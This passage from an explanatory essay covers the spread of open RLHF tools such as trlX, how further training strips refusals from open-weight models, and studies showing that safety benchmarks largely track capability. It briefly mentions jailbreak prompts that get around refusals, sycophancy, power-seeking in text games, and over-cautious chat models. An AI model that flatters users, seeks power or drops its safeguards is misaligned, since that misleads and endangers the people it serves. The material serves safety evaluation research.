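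There is much less evidence that companies took up the offer. The clearest example of outside commercial interest is a tutorial from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which shows customers how to run trlX on a rented machine, using Anthropic's public preference data to make a model more helpful or less harmful. The tutorial doesn't describe a product anyone trained with trlX. It suggests Amazon expected some demand, but a company that rents out GPUs has good reason to explain many ways of using them.

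On the public evidence, trlX was built for business but spread mainly among researchers and hobbyists. When the investors Stewart and Dixit announced their stake in Synth Labs, they praised trlX as one of the best-performing RLHF libraries but didn't name any companies using it, even though doing so would have strengthened their case. However, companies rarely have to disclose their training software, and Lambert's account of private RLHF work at Stability suggests that some commercial use stayed hidden.

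Companies with popular products also had user feedback that a software library couldn't provide. Castricato and Lambert discussed KTO, a method from the startup Contextual AI and Stanford that trains on single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, instead of comparisons. Lambert thought Meta might already be using something like it. Castricato was still planning public datasets for studying the method, including invented product data, because open researchers had no users giving them such ratings.

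### Harder tasks

For the first year or so, open RLHF had little effect on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Lambert said in 2024 that it had not been shown to improve scores much on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on such tests, though this was starting to change. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation, based on a view they share with OpenAI's John Schulman, is that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining and a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them.

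Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has more room to improve a skill, because the model can practise and get feedback on whether it succeeded. Even as a short last step in Tülu 3's training, it raised the largest model's score on the MATH test by 7.4 points. DeepSeek later made it the main part of R1's training.

More recently, preference training raised the average score of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model by 5.5 points, after the model had been trained on checkable tasks. This shows that a fully open recipe could still add several points in 2026, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the checkable tasks.

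Open-weight models as a group are now not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at four months in May 2026. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. A four-month lag means the best open-weight model can do roughly what the best closed model could do four months earlier. It doesn't show how the open model's developers reached that level, and it is a bigger difference in ability when progress is fast.

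Open training tools probably deserve only a small part of the credit. According to Pan's survey of post-training software, the companies that made the largest open-weights models mostly used their own code. They also paid for the pretraining, which Gudibande and colleagues found to matter more than additional fine-tuning data.

Ai2 and Meta both turned the Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, and Ai2's versions scored about two points higher on average at 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a good base model, an open post-training recipe could therefore match a large company's private one, at least on the tests Ai2 chose, though Ai2 still relied on Meta for the base model.

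The result also fits a prediction by Gudibande and colleagues that companies with better base models could defend their lead, while those relying on a public base model and private fine-tuning data would be easier to copy. Open preference training mostly weakened the second group's advantage, so a startup could no longer charge much for training Llama to be polite.

Closed models also contributed to the spread, since they generated or rated much of the data that open groups trained on. Gudibande and colleagues point out that an imitation model is roughly limited by the capabilities of the model it copies. Some of open models' progress may therefore depend on closed models appearing first, which no training library could change. Nobody has worked out how much of it does.

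Companies that write their own training code can still learn from open work, since papers on GRPO and its variants are public and an engineer can read verl's code without mentioning it in a report. Pan's survey would not capture this influence. Even so, open libraries have probably done more to help universities and small companies adapt strong models than to determine how strong those models are.

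### Refusals

Further training can weaken an open-weight model's refusals. This doesn't require reinforcement learning, so trlX probably added little to the risk.

People have ordinary reasons to change what a model refuses. Lambert's lecture mentions a backlash against Llama 2 Chat over how cautious a chat model should be. A safety researcher may need a model that answers everything to build a test set. The same training can also make a model more cautious. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic when trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's safety training had therefore influenced models outside its control, though those models gained little of ChatGPT's factual accuracy.

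Lambert wanted developers to spread caution deliberately. He told Interconnects that someone on Meta's Llama team had asked him what they should do, and that he had suggested releasing their safety data so that anyone could use it to make another open model safer. He thought Meta would lose little, since safety was unlikely to be a competitive advantage. Such data helps developers who want a cautious model but can't stop others from training an incautious one.

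Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining data. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where people can get at it if they remove the refusals. Filtering reduces how much of that knowledge the model learns. But developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so groups like CarperAI that started from another company's finished model couldn't use this method. Filtering also can't remove information that a user supplies later.

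Other defences work on a model that already has hazardous knowledge. Unlearning tries to erase it, and circuit breakers interrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging such methods with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the paper's data, more capable models almost always answered more of these questions correctly. The need for these defences therefore grows as open-weight models improve, whether or not preference training caused the improvement.

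### Do better preference scores mean safer models?

Researchers often present RLHF as safety work and judge it by whether people or other models prefer the results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues mainly examined whether tests like these measure safety or only how capable a model is.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most:

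```
capability score of model i  =  (B · PC1)_i
capability correlation       =  Spearman( capability scores, safety scores )
```

B is the table of scores and PC1 is the list of weights. Combining them gives each model a single number, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. The Spearman correlation then compares the models' rankings by safety and by capability. It is 100% if the two rankings match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping the top two in one ranking lowers it from 100% to 80%.

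The team arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model. Some of the results were:

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers that a model judge likes | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
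| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Hazardous biology questions | Not knowing the answers | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench therefore tracked capability more closely than many capability tests did. It also helped make Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Starling famous. A developer could have raised its score by training a larger model and then advertised the result as progress in alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

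A correlation across different models doesn't show what preference training does to any one of them. If a researcher trains a single base model with DPO and its MT-Bench score rises, a better base model can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be valid, but they think other people will soon ignore the condition this depends on. They cite a bias test whose creators included one part only to check reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported scores from that part as a safety result anyway.

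Preference scores also don't measure safety, even when the base model is held constant. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the stages after SFT nearly tripled the score on AlpacaEval 2, another chat test judged by a model, but lowered the average safety score.

Ren and colleagues found similar hidden damage to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another common measure, which counts only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. By this measure, chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an error about 11.5% higher on average. The choice of measure could therefore hide some of the damage from post-training.

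The team also argues that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, researchers should work on problems that persist. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a project, but it is less convincing as a case against preference training. All 26 chat models had already had some form of fine-tuning, so the results can't show whether the most capable ones would have been as helpful without it. The team's data on base models partly answers this objection, since the correlation with MT-Bench there was 64.2% and some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models. A correlation also can't test Christiano's argument that researchers had to build simple RLHF before they could develop better methods.

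The practical lesson for work with open tools is to measure the specific failure that the training is meant to fix. The studies of over-optimisation and misleading answers that used trlX did this, but CarperAI's own win rates did not, because its annotators ignored harmfulness. CarperAI's chatbot, StableVicuna, did contribute to AdvGLUE++, one of the tests in *Safetywashing*. The test's altered sentences, which are meant to confuse language models, were designed using StableVicuna, Alpaca and Vicuna. Its correlation with capability was 45.8%, just above the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as low.

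Choosing a specific safety test is also difficult. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed. Benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or unsafe content detection often did not, and the correlation between two such rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. This may be because a word like "refusal" covers several behaviours. The study doesn't treat disagreement as proof that a benchmark is badly made.

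In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found problems of both kinds in tests for AI agents, which act through software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

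The F1 score on R-Judge also had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. R-Judge therefore looks more like a capability test when a developer reports F1 than when they report the share of harmless records recognised.

AgentHarm, another test that Wang and colleagues examined, can make a weak model look safe. It gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task the agent completes, but its main score doesn't separate refusing from failing. Of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, had the best AgentHarm score, at 0.89. It also recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may reflect good refusal training or just poor tool use. If the cause was poor tool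 use, reinforcement learning that made the model a better agent would lower its safety score, even if it refused just as often.
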